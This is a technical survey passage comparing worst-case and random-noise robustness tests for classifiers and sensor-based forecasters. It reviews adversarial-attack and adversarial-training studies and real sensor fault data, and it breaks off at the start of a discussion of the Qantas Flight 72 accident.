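Several studies of classifiers make this comparison by measuring the size of the disturbance needed to change the assigned class, rather than the error it causes. Their results have a counterpart for predictors, since a tolerance τ divides windows into those that pass and those that fail. For a linear predictor with weights w and no clean error, the shortest disturbance that causes a failure has Euclidean length τ/‖w‖₂.

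*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compares two distances for a linear classifier with d inputs and two classes. The first is the distance from a point to the boundary between the classes. The second is the radius of a sphere centred on the point, chosen so that a random disturbance landing on the sphere changes the class with a small probability q. For q below 1/12, the radius is between √d/√(2 ln(2/q)) and √d/√(1 − 12q) times the distance to the boundary. At q = 1%, the range is 0.31√d to 1.07√d. The theorem needs no condition on curvature because the boundary is flat.

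A normal approximation gives a more precise figure. The part of a random disturbance that points straight at the boundary has a standard deviation of about 1/√d of the total length and exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in 1% of draws, so the radius should be about 0.43√d times the distance. Fawzi and colleagues measured both quantities for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a wide gap between two classes. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, they measured 0.97 for random noise and 0.08 for the worst case, a ratio of about 12, as predicted. On small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs, they measured 0.94 and 0.04, a ratio of 23.5, which is close to the predicted 24.

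These lengths are Euclidean, which is why the theorem contains no norm ratio. Franceschi and colleagues extended it to other norms. For noise drawn uniformly from the l-infinity cube, the gap between random and worst-case robustness equals ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ up to constants, the same ratio as in the table above. They point out that a classifier using only one input has no such gap. They model sparse noise by drawing from a ball that limits the sum of the absolute changes, but this noise is much milder than a spike mixture. With many inputs, each change has a kurtosis of about 6, compared with 37 in the running example.

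*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) adds an intermediate case, semi-random noise. The tester picks m directions at random, then searches for the shortest harmful disturbance that combines them. For a linear classifier, its length is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. This factor is 1 when m = d, because the search covers the whole input space, and only 10 when m is 1% of d. The estimate is accurate when m is large, with constants between 0.8 and 1.3 from about m = 250 in the setting the paper plots. For a single random direction, the same formulas allow a factor anywhere from 0.31√d to 33√d, because a disturbance almost parallel to the boundary must be very long to cross it.

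For nonlinear classifiers, the 2016 theorem requires a smooth boundary with little curvature. Curvature is measured by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point and stays on one side of it, and the theorem uses the smallest such ball over all boundary points and both sides. Its radius must be at least 5d/m times the input's distance from the boundary, and considerably more when m is small. The √(d/m) rule then holds with slightly wider constants. The researchers could not measure the curvature of real networks directly, so they relied on two-dimensional cross-sections and on how closely the rule matched the lengths they measured.

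Franceschi and colleagues use a condition that also allows kinks, such as those a ReLU network produces. Near the closest boundary point, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes, and the gap between the planes widens the constants. The gradient at that point replaces the weights. This condition applies only within a certain distance of the window, whereas the 2016 theorem limits the curvature of the whole boundary between two classes.

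Many sensor faults resemble semi-random noise in that they follow a few simple patterns. However, the theorem concerns directions chosen at random, and sensor drift is not random with respect to the predictor, so the theorem can overstate how large a harmful drift must be. A drift made of an offset and a constant slope combines only two directions. For 100 readings, √(100/2) would suggest that a harmful drift must be about seven times as long as the worst disturbance. For the mean, the true factor is 1, because the worst direction is an equal offset in every reading, which is itself a drift of this kind.

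### Classifiers that appear stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, ask how likely random testing is to reveal a nearby failure. Suppose a point lies at distance a from a flat boundary, and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius R around the point. The probability that one draw crosses the boundary is then at most

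½ · (1 − a²/R²)^(n/2).

With 100 inputs, the probability is about 3 in 10 million for noise of up to twice the distance and 6.5% for noise of up to five times the distance. With 3,072 inputs, the probability at five times the distance falls to about 3 × 10^−28.

A classifier is deterministically stable at a point if no disturbance up to a given length changes its output, and probabilistically stable if random disturbances rarely change it. The exact worst-case test checks for deterministic stability, and the mixture test checks for probabilistic stability.

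How much the two tests differ depends on a margin. Sutton and colleagues model two classes that each fill half of a ball, with the flat faces towards each other. When the dimension n is high, most points lie close to the flat faces, and random noise moves a point only about R/√n towards the boundary. If a fixed gap separates the faces, this movement is too small to cross it. Without a gap, the typical distance to the boundary shrinks at the same rate as the movement, so random noise keeps changing a noticeable share of labels however large n becomes. For a predictor, the margin is the tolerance minus the clean error. Random testing is therefore more likely to find failures in a predictor whose clean errors are near the tolerance than in one that is accurate but fragile.

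The result is weaker for sensor data because the ball has a fixed radius, whereas noise of a fixed size u on each reading has a total length of about u√n. Sutton and colleagues warn about this growth when the l-infinity norm is fixed. Inserting R = u√n into the formula gives a limit of about ½·exp(−a²/(2u²)), which no longer falls as the window gets longer unless a grows too. For the mean, a grows as τ√n, but for the last-value rule it stays at τ, so a longer window does not make failures rarer.

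The noise also differs in shape. A draw from a high-dimensional ball looks normally distributed on any single reading, with no spikes. Normal noise with the mixture's variance would make the last-value rule exceed a tolerance of 0.5 in about 0.1% of windows, compared with 2% under the mixture.

Trained networks also failed under random noise more often than the flat-boundary formula allows. On small colour photographs, 2,000 random draws at ten times the length of a known attack should reveal errors on at most 0.02% of vulnerable images, but Sutton and colleagues' networks mislabelled about 41% of them. Either the boundaries curve or the known attacks were longer than necessary. If the true distances to the boundary were about 30% shorter than the known attacks, a flat boundary could produce roughly that rate.

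### What a fair comparison holds equal

So far, both tests have had the same largest change, 1, but they differ in energy, the sum of the squared changes. A saturated perturbation at ε = 1 has an energy of 100 × 1² = 100. A mixture draw averages 100 × 0.0233, or about 2.3, with 2.0 from spikes and 0.3 from ordinary noise. The saturated perturbation therefore has 43 times the energy, and the square root of 43 is 6.6, the factor ε/σ in the formula above.

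This separates two reasons the worst case is larger. For the last-value rule, energy accounts for the whole difference between 1 and 0.153. For the mean, energy accounts for a factor of 6.6 and the matching signs for another factor of 10.

A tester could remove the energy difference by lowering ε to 0.153, so that a saturated perturbation also has an energy of 2.3. All the saturated results then shrink by the same factor, so the last value, mean and median still tie. The tester could also let the worst disturbance distribute an energy of 2.3 over the readings in any way, or match the number of large changes by letting any two readings change by up to 1 while the rest stay unchanged. The table gives the largest error under each limit.

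| Predictor | Every reading by up to 1 | Total energy 2.3 | Two readings by up to 1 | Mixture, root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1 | 1.53 | 1 | 0.153 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Median | 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Two-point extrapolator | 3 | 3.41 | 3 | 0.341 |
| Hundred weights of ±0.1 | 10 | 1.53 | 0.2 | 0.153 |

When both tests use the same energy, the worst case is exactly ten times the root-mean-square error for every linear predictor in the table. The worst disturbance of energy E shifts the output by √E·‖w‖₂, so both tests depend on the same norm and rank linear predictors in the same order. The factor of ten is √n, as in the theorems for Euclidean lengths. The counterexamples above therefore rely on the shape of the l-infinity cube, which lets the tester change every reading by the maximum amount. The median is an exception because it is not linear.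 It has a lower root-mean-square error than the mean but a higher worst case, since raising 51 readings by 0.21 moves the median by the same amount.

For sensors, an energy limit allows the whole disturbance to fall on one reading, which then changes by 1.53, more than the instrument's stated limit of 1. It can also exclude a long, small offset that an l-infinity limit would allow. Matching by count suits faults known to affect few readings, but a limit of two excludes the 32% of mixture windows that contain three or more spikes. The count also leaves out the ordinary noise, which strictly speaking alters every reading.

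The choice matters more as the number of inputs grows. Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which each of m inputs contains a weak trace of the target. The best predictor gives every input a weight of 1/√m, and its clean mean squared error is 1/m. With 100 inputs, the error is 0.01 and the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is 10. With 10,000 inputs, the error falls to 0.0001, but ‖w‖₁ rises to 100. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the worst-case shift of the output therefore rises from 1 to 10.

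Part of this effect comes from the fixed limit. The trace of the target in each input shrinks as 1/√m, so a change of 0.1 is about the size of a typical trace when there are 100 inputs and ten times that size when there are 10,000. If the limit shrank at the same rate, the worst-case shift would stay at 1. Ribeiro and Schön show that rescaling the inputs is equivalent to rescaling the permitted disturbance, and that keeping the inputs' Euclidean length constant gives different results from keeping their largest entry roughly constant.

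A fixed ε is easier to justify for a single thermometer, because its readings do not shrink as the window gets longer. In a plain average, the weight on each reading shrinks instead. Going from 100 readings to 10,000 leaves the mean's worst-case error at 1 but reduces its root-mean-square error under the mixture from 0.015 to 0.0015, so the ratio of worst-case to root-mean-square error grows tenfold.

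## What experiments show about transfer between dense and concentrated disturbances

In experiments on images, training a classifier against small changes to every pixel gave much weaker protection against large changes to a few pixels. The evidence for forecasters is less direct. Researchers have varied how many readings, moments or sensors an attack may alter, but mostly on models with no training against disturbances. Those results show where forecasters are vulnerable, but provide little evidence about whether protection against one kind of disturbance carries over to the other.

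### Attacks on a fraction of the window

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six pretrained forecasters, which users can apply to new series without further training. In most tests each model received L = 128 past values. The attack had to satisfy two limits at once:

‖d‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖d‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in d. With r = 1, this is the cube of the ordinary worst-case test. With r = 0.25, only 32 of the 128 values may change. Finding the most harmful 32 would be expensive, so the researchers altered the last ones by default, having found that values close to the forecast usually matter most. The attack therefore hits a continuous block at the end of the window, unlike scattered spikes.

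The researchers multiplied ε by the variance of each window to make different series comparable. If applied literally, this scaling makes the limit depend on the unit of measurement. For temperatures with a standard deviation of 4 °C, ε = 0.25 permits changes of 4 °C, or one standard deviation. For temperatures with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, it permits changes of about 0.06 °C, or an eighth of a standard deviation. Standardizing each window first avoids this problem.

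The table gives the increase in mean absolute error as a multiple of the clean error, so 1 means the error doubled. Each figure is an average over eight datasets and 16 combinations of r and ε, both of which ranged from 0.25 to 1. SimBA is a random search that needs only the model's outputs.

| Forecaster | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.2 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
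| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 1.35 |
| Chronos | not applicable | 0.43 |

TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable: its error on solar-power data rose to almost 50 times its clean error. PGD does not work on the last two models because they convert readings into discrete categories. PGD did little damage to TimeMoE, but SimBA did more than twice as much within the same limits, so PGD's gradient search must have missed more harmful disturbances. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the way TimeMoE routes inputs to different parts of the network disrupts the gradient.

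Error rose with both r and ε, but averaging over all 16 combinations hides whether changing many readings slightly does more harm than changing a few readings a lot. A fair comparison would be between r = 1 with ε = 0.25 and r = 0.25 with ε = 1, which allow the same total change. For a linear predictor, the second, concentrated attack does more harm if the last quarter of the window carries more than a quarter of the absolute weight. It is four times as harmful as the first for the last-value rule and equally harmful for the mean. Recent values had the most effect on these forecasters' predictions, so the concentrated attack would probably do more damage to them too.

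With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 past values increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. However, r is the fraction of values altered, so the number of altered values also rose from 64 to 256.

### Attacks on selected moments

An attacker or a fault may affect the input only occasionally. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on a convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. The attack computes a prediction interval at each step and changes the input only if the interval is wider than about 90% of recent ones. It alters fewer than 10% of steps, and each change is at most 5%, 10% or 15% of the range of the data. These changes are rare, like the large spikes in a spike mixture, but they are small.

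In the main result, the error under the selective attack was up to 2.42 times the error under an attack that ignores the intervals and strikes about as often. On data from 25 homes in the Austin area, with a 5% limit and an iterative search, the root-mean-square error over the attacked steps was 0.241 for the selective attack and 0.100 for the other.

The selective attack may have chosen steps that are hard to forecast even without a disturbance. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but it normally indicates uncertainty, and many of their attacks fell in periods of peak demand. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% increased the selective attack's error only from 0.241 to 0.289, while the other attack's error rose from 0.100 to 0.177. Extending both trends in a straight line to a limit of zero gives errors of about 0.22 and 0.06 with no attack. On this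 rough estimate, the choice of steps explains the gap between the two attacks' errors better than the disturbances do.

### Attacks on a few of many series

An earlier study, *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022), concentrated the disturbance in a few series. Its forecaster, DeepVAR, predicts ten related series together. The attacker tries to worsen the forecast for one series by altering up to κ of the other nine, with a limit on the change to each value. The attacker may change every past value of a chosen series, so "sparse" refers to the number of series altered, not the number of time steps.

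The simpler of the two attacks runs PGD on all the series, then keeps only the changes to the κ series with the largest total change. On electricity data, it raised the forecasting loss by 20% with one altered series and by 102% with five. The second attack learns which series to alter while it optimizes the changes, and it raised the loss by 50% with one altered series.

Liu and colleagues also compared three defences. The first adds random noise to the training data. The second, randomized smoothing, also averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of the input. The third, mini-max training, alternates between improving a generator of sparse disturbances and training the forecaster to withstand them. The losses below are for electricity data under the second attack.

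| Altered series | No defence | Noise in training | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Adding random noise to every reading improved forecasts when there was no attack, but did not reliably protect against a disturbance in one series. When the attack altered only one series, all three defences did worse than no defence. Mini-max training, which uses sparse disturbances, helped most when the attack covered five or all nine series. This is some evidence that protection can carry over from concentrated to broader disturbances, although the training and the attack used the same kind of generator.

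Smoothing also guarantees that, for s series and noise with standard deviation σ, the cumulative probabilities of the smoothed forecast change by at most √s/σ times the Euclidean length of the disturbance. This length is the same for one change of 1 as for 100 changes of 0.1. The guarantee is also very weak for large disturbances. With ten series and σ = 0.1, the limit reaches 1 at a length of about 0.03, and beyond that it rules nothing out.

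### How a network can remove small changes

A digit classifier shows how training at one magnitude bound can fail above it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* trained the network with PGD on MNIST, using ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and found that filters in the first layer had become thresholds, which return zero for any pixel below a certain value.

Two ReLU units are enough to reproduce the effect:

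g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7).

The function g returns 0 for pixel values of 0.3 or less and 0.4 for values of 0.7 or more. Most MNIST pixels have values near 0 (black) or 1 (white). Changing a pure black or white pixel by 0.3 or less doesn't change g's output. If an image contains only such pixels, the rest of the network receives the same input as it would for the clean image, even if the attack alters every pixel.

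The protection ends at the threshold, so raising a black pixel by 0.5 gives g = 0.2, half the value for white, and raising it by 0.7 makes it indistinguishable from white. An attack on a few pixels can use changes of this size, and training at ε = 0.3 did not include them. The thresholds also make the resulting failures harder to find, because g is flat below 0.3 and a gradient search stalls there.

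A forecaster cannot copy this method directly, because sensor readings take intermediate values. A threshold that merged 20.1 °C with 20.4 °C would also remove real changes. The forecaster could instead ignore differences of up to 0.3 °C between the latest reading and the recent average, but this would only reduce a 5 °C spike to 4.7 °C. Huber's estimator, by contrast, limits only large deviations.

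### Why protection against one norm can weaken another

Researchers usually represent concentrated changes with an l1 limit, ‖d‖₁ = |d_1| + … + |d_n| ≤ B, which restricts the total change and lets the attacker distribute it freely. For a linear predictor with no clean error, the most harmful choice is to spend the whole budget on the reading with the largest weight:

worst error under an l1 limit = B · max|w_i|.

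Under an l-infinity limit the worst error is ε‖w‖₁, so training against l-infinity disturbances favours a small total weight, even if it all falls on one reading. Training against l1 disturbances instead favours small individual weights. The mean in the running example has both properties, since its weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 0.01.

The aims conflict when some inputs are more informative than others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that such a conflict exists for a classification problem with one strong input and many weak ones. A similar conflict arises in regression. Suppose one sensor reads y directly and each of 100 others reads y/10. A predictor can put weight a on the first sensor and (1 − a)/10 on each of the others, and it then returns y whatever the value of a. With ε = 0.1 and B = 1, the worst errors are

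l-infinity: 0.1a + (1 − a)
l1: the larger of a and (1 − a)/10.

Using only the strong sensor gives an error of 0.1 under the dense disturbance and 1 under the concentrated one. Using only the weak sensors reverses these errors. The larger of the two errors is smallest at a ≈ 0.53, where both are about 0.53.

### Training with noise and with several attacks

Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, measured the gap on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. Each image has 3,072 inputs on a scale of 0 to 1. The l-infinity limit was 0.031 and the l1 limit was 12. Moving every input by 0.031 makes a total change of 95, about eight times the l1 limit, but the l1 attack could concentrate its smaller total on a few inputs.

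The researchers also added random noise to the input during both training and use. They compared three noise distributions with the same total variance and adjusted the amount of noise for each input. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all three attacks (l-infinity, l2 and l1).

| Training | Clean | l-infinity attack | l1 attack | All three attacks |
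|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 84.6 | 48.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| PGD, l-infinity, uniform noise | 85.1 | 42.7 | 28.6 | 26.6 |
| PGD, l-infinity, normal noise | 80.7 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| PGD, l-infinity, Laplace noise | 83.0 | 44.8 | 40.1 | 35.6 |
| PGD, l2 | 89.3 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 25.1 |

The classifier trained only on l-infinity attacks lost most of its accuracy under the l1 attack. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a faster form of l-infinity training had the same weakness, with 47.8% accuracy under the l-infinity attack and 14.8% under the l1 attack. Adding Laplace noise raised the l1 accuracy to 37.4% and lowered the l-infinity accuracy only slightly, to 46.1%, so it improved protection against concentrated changes with little loss of protection against dense ones.

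Accuracy under the l1 attack was lowest with uniform noise, higher with normal noise and highest with Laplace noise, the same order as their kurtosis (1.8, 3 and 6). Patil and colleagues attribute this to the extreme values that Laplace noise produces more often. They did not test a spike mixture, which has much heavier tails still. Their attacks accounted for the noise by averaging the network's output over eight draws before computing each gradient.

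The shape of the noise makes no difference to a linear predictor trained on squared error, because independent, zero-mean noise affects the average squared error only through its variance. Any benefit of heavy tails in regression must therefore come from a nonlinear model or a different loss.

Training against several attacks at once is more direct but slower. Patil and colleagues reran two such methods. Tramèr and Boneh's method averages the loss over the attack types and reached 40.4% against all three. A later method, multi steepest descent, picks one of the three attack types at each step of the search and reached 47.0%. Its training took about 28 hours, compared with 7 hours for PGD with Laplace noise.

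For transfer in the opposite direction, Patil and colleagues cite an early finding by Maini and others that training on l1 attacks alone gave very low robustness to every type of attack, including l1. More recent l1 training has worked better, at least against l1 attacks.

### How concentrated an l1 attack needs to be

An ℓ1 limit permits large changes to individual inputs but does not require them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much an attack's success depends on such changes. They fixed the total budget B at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, added a cap c on the change to any single input, and lowered c in steps from 1, the full pixel range, to 2/255.

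The tests covered six ordinary classifiers and three attacks. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success with a cap of 32/255 (about 0.13) or less. The median share of success kept was 97%, and the median largest change fell by 80%. On ImageNet, one attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

The capped disturbances were still far from dense. For that ResNet-50, the effective number of altered inputs (the squared norm ratio of the disturbance) rose from 215 to 1,770 at equal total change, or from 0.1% to 1.2% of an image's 150,528 inputs. Ordinary classifiers are therefore vulnerable to small changes in a small share of inputs, and the large spikes that an l1 attack finds may not be necessary for the attack to succeed.

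For a transformer-based classifier trained against l-infinity attacks, however, the same attack fell below 95% of its uncapped success at every cap tested, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The training had plausibly removed much of the weakness to small changes, so the remaining failures needed large ones. On ImageNet the uncapped attack succeeded on only 20.8% of images, compared with 63.5% and 89.0% for the two ordinary models. This suggests that the protection from l-infinity training partly carried over to this attack, although the models also differ in design. A second attack seemed to lose little success under a cap of 4/255 on the robust ImageNet model, but it succeeded on only 6.0% of images without a cap, so it had probably missed most of the failures.

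Attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against l1 attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with no cap on the change to each input, and 8.4% of the time with a cap of 32/255. The l1 training therefore also protected against the same total change spread more evenly. This result does not extend to fully dense disturbances, because moving every input by 0.031 would take 24 times that total.

Shirian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when they searched within the cap than when their finished disturbance was clipped to fit it. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when it searched within the cap and 47% when its result was clipped. For another attack, the figures were 92% and 4%. Clipping removes part of the disturbance without letting the search use that budget elsewhere. The simpler attack on DeepVAR has a similar flaw, because it discards most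 of the altered series only after the search has finished.

A search can also find fewer failures when more disturbances are allowed. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped disturbance was also allowed in the uncapped test, so the uncapped search had missed some failures. A tester who wants to know how a model handles concentrated changes should therefore try several caps and keep the worst result for each window.

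### Which results apply to predictors

The effect of a cap can be calculated exactly for linear predictors. With a total budget B and a cap c on the change to each reading, the most harmful disturbance changes the B/c readings with the largest absolute weights by c each. The table uses the running example with B = 1 and c = 0.1, so the capped attack must change at least ten readings to use its full budget.

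| Predictor | Worst error without a cap | With the cap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Two-point extrapolator | 2 | 0.3 | 15% |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Hundred weights of ±0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

The median again needs a separate argument. Its worst disturbance raises 51 readings by 1/51 each, which is already below the cap. The finding that large changes are mostly unnecessary should therefore hold for predictors that spread their weight over many readings, but not for those that rely on the latest few. The forecasters that Zhang and colleagues tested were most sensitive to recent values, so some may behave more like the predictors in the first two rows.

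Success rates are also less informative for regression than for classification, because a label either changes or stays the same, while a forecast can shift by any amount. If a spike shifts a forecast by 5 °C and a capped disturbance shifts it by 0.6 °C, both attacks succeed at a tolerance of 0.5 °C, even though the cap reduced the shift by 88%. A study that applied the image results to forecasting would need to report both the success rate and the size of the shift.

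The way many forecasters scale their inputs also makes them vulnerable to spikes. Four of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested subtract the window's mean and divide by its standard deviation, then reverse the scaling on the forecast. Suppose 128 readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one ordinary reading becomes 20. The standard deviation roughly doubles, so the other 127 readings reach the network at about half their normal size. By contrast, changing every reading by at most 0.1 alters the standard deviation by at most 10%. Reversing the scaling would cancel the shrinkage of the other readings if the network were linear, but a nonlinear network may respond differently to the shrunken window. Image classifiers that scale pixels by fixed constants do not have this problem at the input.

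The example with one strong sensor and 100 weak ones shows that the conflict between norms applies to regression, at least for linear predictors. How large the conflict is for trained forecasters remains uncertain. Neither the six pretrained models nor the forecaster in *INTARG* had adversarial training. The defences for DeepVAR were tested against attacks on whole series, with every change below a set limit. None of the three studies trained a forecaster against small changes to every reading and then tested it with a few large spikes, or trained one with heavy-tailed noise and then tested it at the magnitude limit.

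## What real sensor failures contain that the models leave out

The experiments on transfer used disturbances that a researcher designed or a search algorithm found. Recorded failures often match neither test model. A failing sensor can give wrong readings for days, the failure of one type of battery can disable a whole network, and many readings never arrive. A test result applies to such failures only if the test accounts for how long they last, which sensors they affect together and when they occur.

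### Fault rates in four deployments

Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2010), in *Sensor Faults*, searched the records of four wireless sensor networks for three kinds of fault. A short fault is a spike in a single reading. A noise fault raises the variance of many successive readings, and a constant fault holds the sensor at one abnormal value.

| Network | Quantity and interval | Main faults | Share of readings |
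|---|---|---|---|
| SensorScope, 64 weather stations, six months | air temperature, 30 seconds | spikes | about 0.01% |
| Intel laboratory, 54 nodes, February to April 2004 | indoor temperature, 30 seconds | noise and constant faults lasting days | close to 20% |
| Great Duck Island, 15 nodes, three months | light, humidity and pressure, 5 minutes | spikes | about 0.05% for light, less for the others |
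| Lake Fulmor, nine buoys, one day | chlorophyll, 10 seconds | noise and constant faults | up to 35% on one buoy |

The 20% comes from the study's summary, which gives it for an unnamed long dataset, and only the Intel laboratory fits.

At the SensorScope rate, about 1% of 100-reading windows contain a spike, compared with 87% in the running example. Even at the worst station, where slightly more than 0.07% of readings are spikes, only about 7% of windows would contain one. The running example's p = 0.02 is therefore far too high for these thermometers. In the Intel laboratory data, the researchers found only six spikes in the whole record, but failing batteries corrupted the last few days. A spike mixture fitted to those six spikes would miss nearly all the bad readings.

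These rates are probably too low for faults of all kinds, because the researchers had no reference instruments and relied on visual inspection and simple rules. Those methods can miss a miscalibrated thermometer that always reads 2 °C too high, since its readings still follow the daily cycle. The rates also depend on how a fault is defined. Robert Szewczyk and colleagues, who analysed a Great Duck Island deployment in 2004, classified between 3% and 60% of each sensor's data as faulty.

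All four datasets date from 2002 to 2006, and more recent evidence covers the form of faults more than their frequency. Attarha and Förster (2024), in *Sensing the Unknowns*, recorded readings from aged, overheated and soil-covered sensors next to healthy ones. The faulty readings combined offsets, scaling errors and noise in ways that no single-fault formula reproduced. The researchers labelled readings by the manufacturer's stated accuracy, ±50 parts per million for carbon dioxide. If a tester sets ε to the same accuracy, every reading they labelled faulty lies outside the cube by definition.

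### How large the faults are

Balaban, Saxena and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, collected fault sizes from earlier publications.

| Fault | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value | 20% |
| Drift, at its end | 6% to 75% of the nominal value | 29% |
| Scaling down | factor of 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.45 |
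| Scaling up | factor of 2.5 to 4.8 | 3.28 |

For a thermometer reading 20 °C, an offset of 20% is 4 °C, eight times a stated accuracy of 0.5 °C. But the size of a 20% offset depends on the temperature scale. The same temperature is 68 °F, and 20% of that is 13.6 °F, or about 7.6 °C. Engineers should therefore record offsets in physical units.

Balaban and colleagues found few published records of real faults and simulated the faults in their own experiments. Their medians summarize the cases that other researchers chose to publish and don't measure how often each fault occurs.

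Scaling faults also make the error depend on the reading. With a factor of 0.45, a sensor reads 11 °C too low at a true temperature of 20 °C but only 2.75 °C too low at 5 °C. The cube contains such a fault as long as every change stays within ε. The spike mixture draws its disturbances independently of the reading, so it reproduces this pattern only by chance.

### Persistence

In the running example, a constant offset of 0.5 lies inside the cube for ε = 1, so the exact worst-case test covers it. The spike mixture never changes a reading by an amount between 0.1 and 1, so it never draws this offset. Passing the mixture test gives no evidence about such offsets.

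An offset of 0.5 is not a saturated perturbation, since it does not reach ε. For a neural network, a test that tries only the corners could miss its effect. The tester can check offsets by shifting the whole window by amounts from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.05, which takes only 41 runs per window.

A predictor can fail the worst-case test without being sensitive to offsets. The two-point extrapolator has a worst-case error of 3, but an offset of 0.5 shifts its output by only 0.5 because its weights add up to 1. The table gives the four predictors' errors without the ordinary noise.

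| Fault | Last value | Mean | Median | Extrapolator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 0.5 in the latest 10 readings | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Offset of 0.5 in the latest 60 readings | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Offset of 0.5 in all 100 readings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drift rising steadily to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.505 |

The median, which does best under the spike mixture, is unaffected by a recent offset, but it does worse than the mean once the offset covers more than half of the window. The effect of a fault therefore depends on its length relative to the window. At one reading every 30 seconds, a window of 100 readings covers 50 minutes, so a day-long fault completely fills about 2,800 successive windows. In those windows, none of the four predictors can recover the true value from that sensor alone.

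### Failures that several sensors share

The Intel nodes ran out of battery power at about the same time, so their faults coincided. This contradicts the introduction to Sharma and colleagues' study, which reports no correlation among faults. Sharma's team had to leave out one detection method for the Intel data because it assumes that sensors fail independently.

Suppose a predictor takes the median of nine thermometers in one room, and each thermometer is badly wrong in 1% of windows. The median goes badly wrong only if at least five thermometers fail in the same window. If failures are independent, this happens about once in 80 million windows. If a shared power supply causes all the failures, it happens once in 100 windows.

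The cube allows errors in every channel at once, provided each stays within its own limit. A mixture that draws each channel's noise independently makes simultaneous spikes so rare that passing the test greatly overstates the value of redundant sensors. The worst-case test can be too pessimistic. A predictor that uses the difference between two thermometers has a worst-case error of 2ε, when one reads too high and the other too low. But a shared supply fault that raises both readings equally leaves the difference unchanged. Before rejecting such a predictor, an engineer would need to know whether the two thermometers can fail in opposite directions.

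### Missing readings

In the Intel laboratory, only about half of the samples reached the base station. On Great Duck Island, each of the 15 nodes lost more than 60% of its readings on at least 18 days.

A missing reading has no disturbance d until software fills the gap. If the true temperature is 20 °C and the software enters zero, the disturbance is −20 °C. If it repeats the previous reading of 19.8 °C, the disturbance is −0.2 °C. With ε = 0.5 °C, only the second disturbance lies inside the cube. A tester who leaves out the gap-filling software is therefore testing a different system from the one in service.

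Gaps also cluster. Balaban and colleagues report a median of eight dropouts for intermittent faults, spread over a median of 23% of the record. Eight dropouts at independent random times would fall that close together in only about one record in 4,600. On Great Duck Island, there were 12 readings an hour. If 60% of readings were lost independently, the latest 12 would all be missing in about 0.2% of windows, while an hour-long outage removes all 12. A spike mixture with large spikes could stand in for scattered zeros, but passing that test would be little evidence that a predictor can handle outages.

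Filling in a sensor reading with zero can worsen a learned controller's performance. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) replaced one sensor signal of simulated walking and swimming robots with a constant value of 0 or 5. Controllers trained with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning method, lost performance rapidly. Controllers trained with two other methods were more robust, but they also got worse.

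The researchers then trained soft actor-critic controllers with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.2) on that signal. These controllers learned to ignore the sensor, which turned out not to be essential for the tasks. A controller that ignores a signal is also safe when the signal sticks at 5, so small random noise in training can protect against a large persistent fault, but only if the other sensors supply enough information.

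### Timing and Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched down twice without a command from its pilots, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to spikes in the data from one of the aircraft's three air-data units and to a flaw in the software that filtered them.

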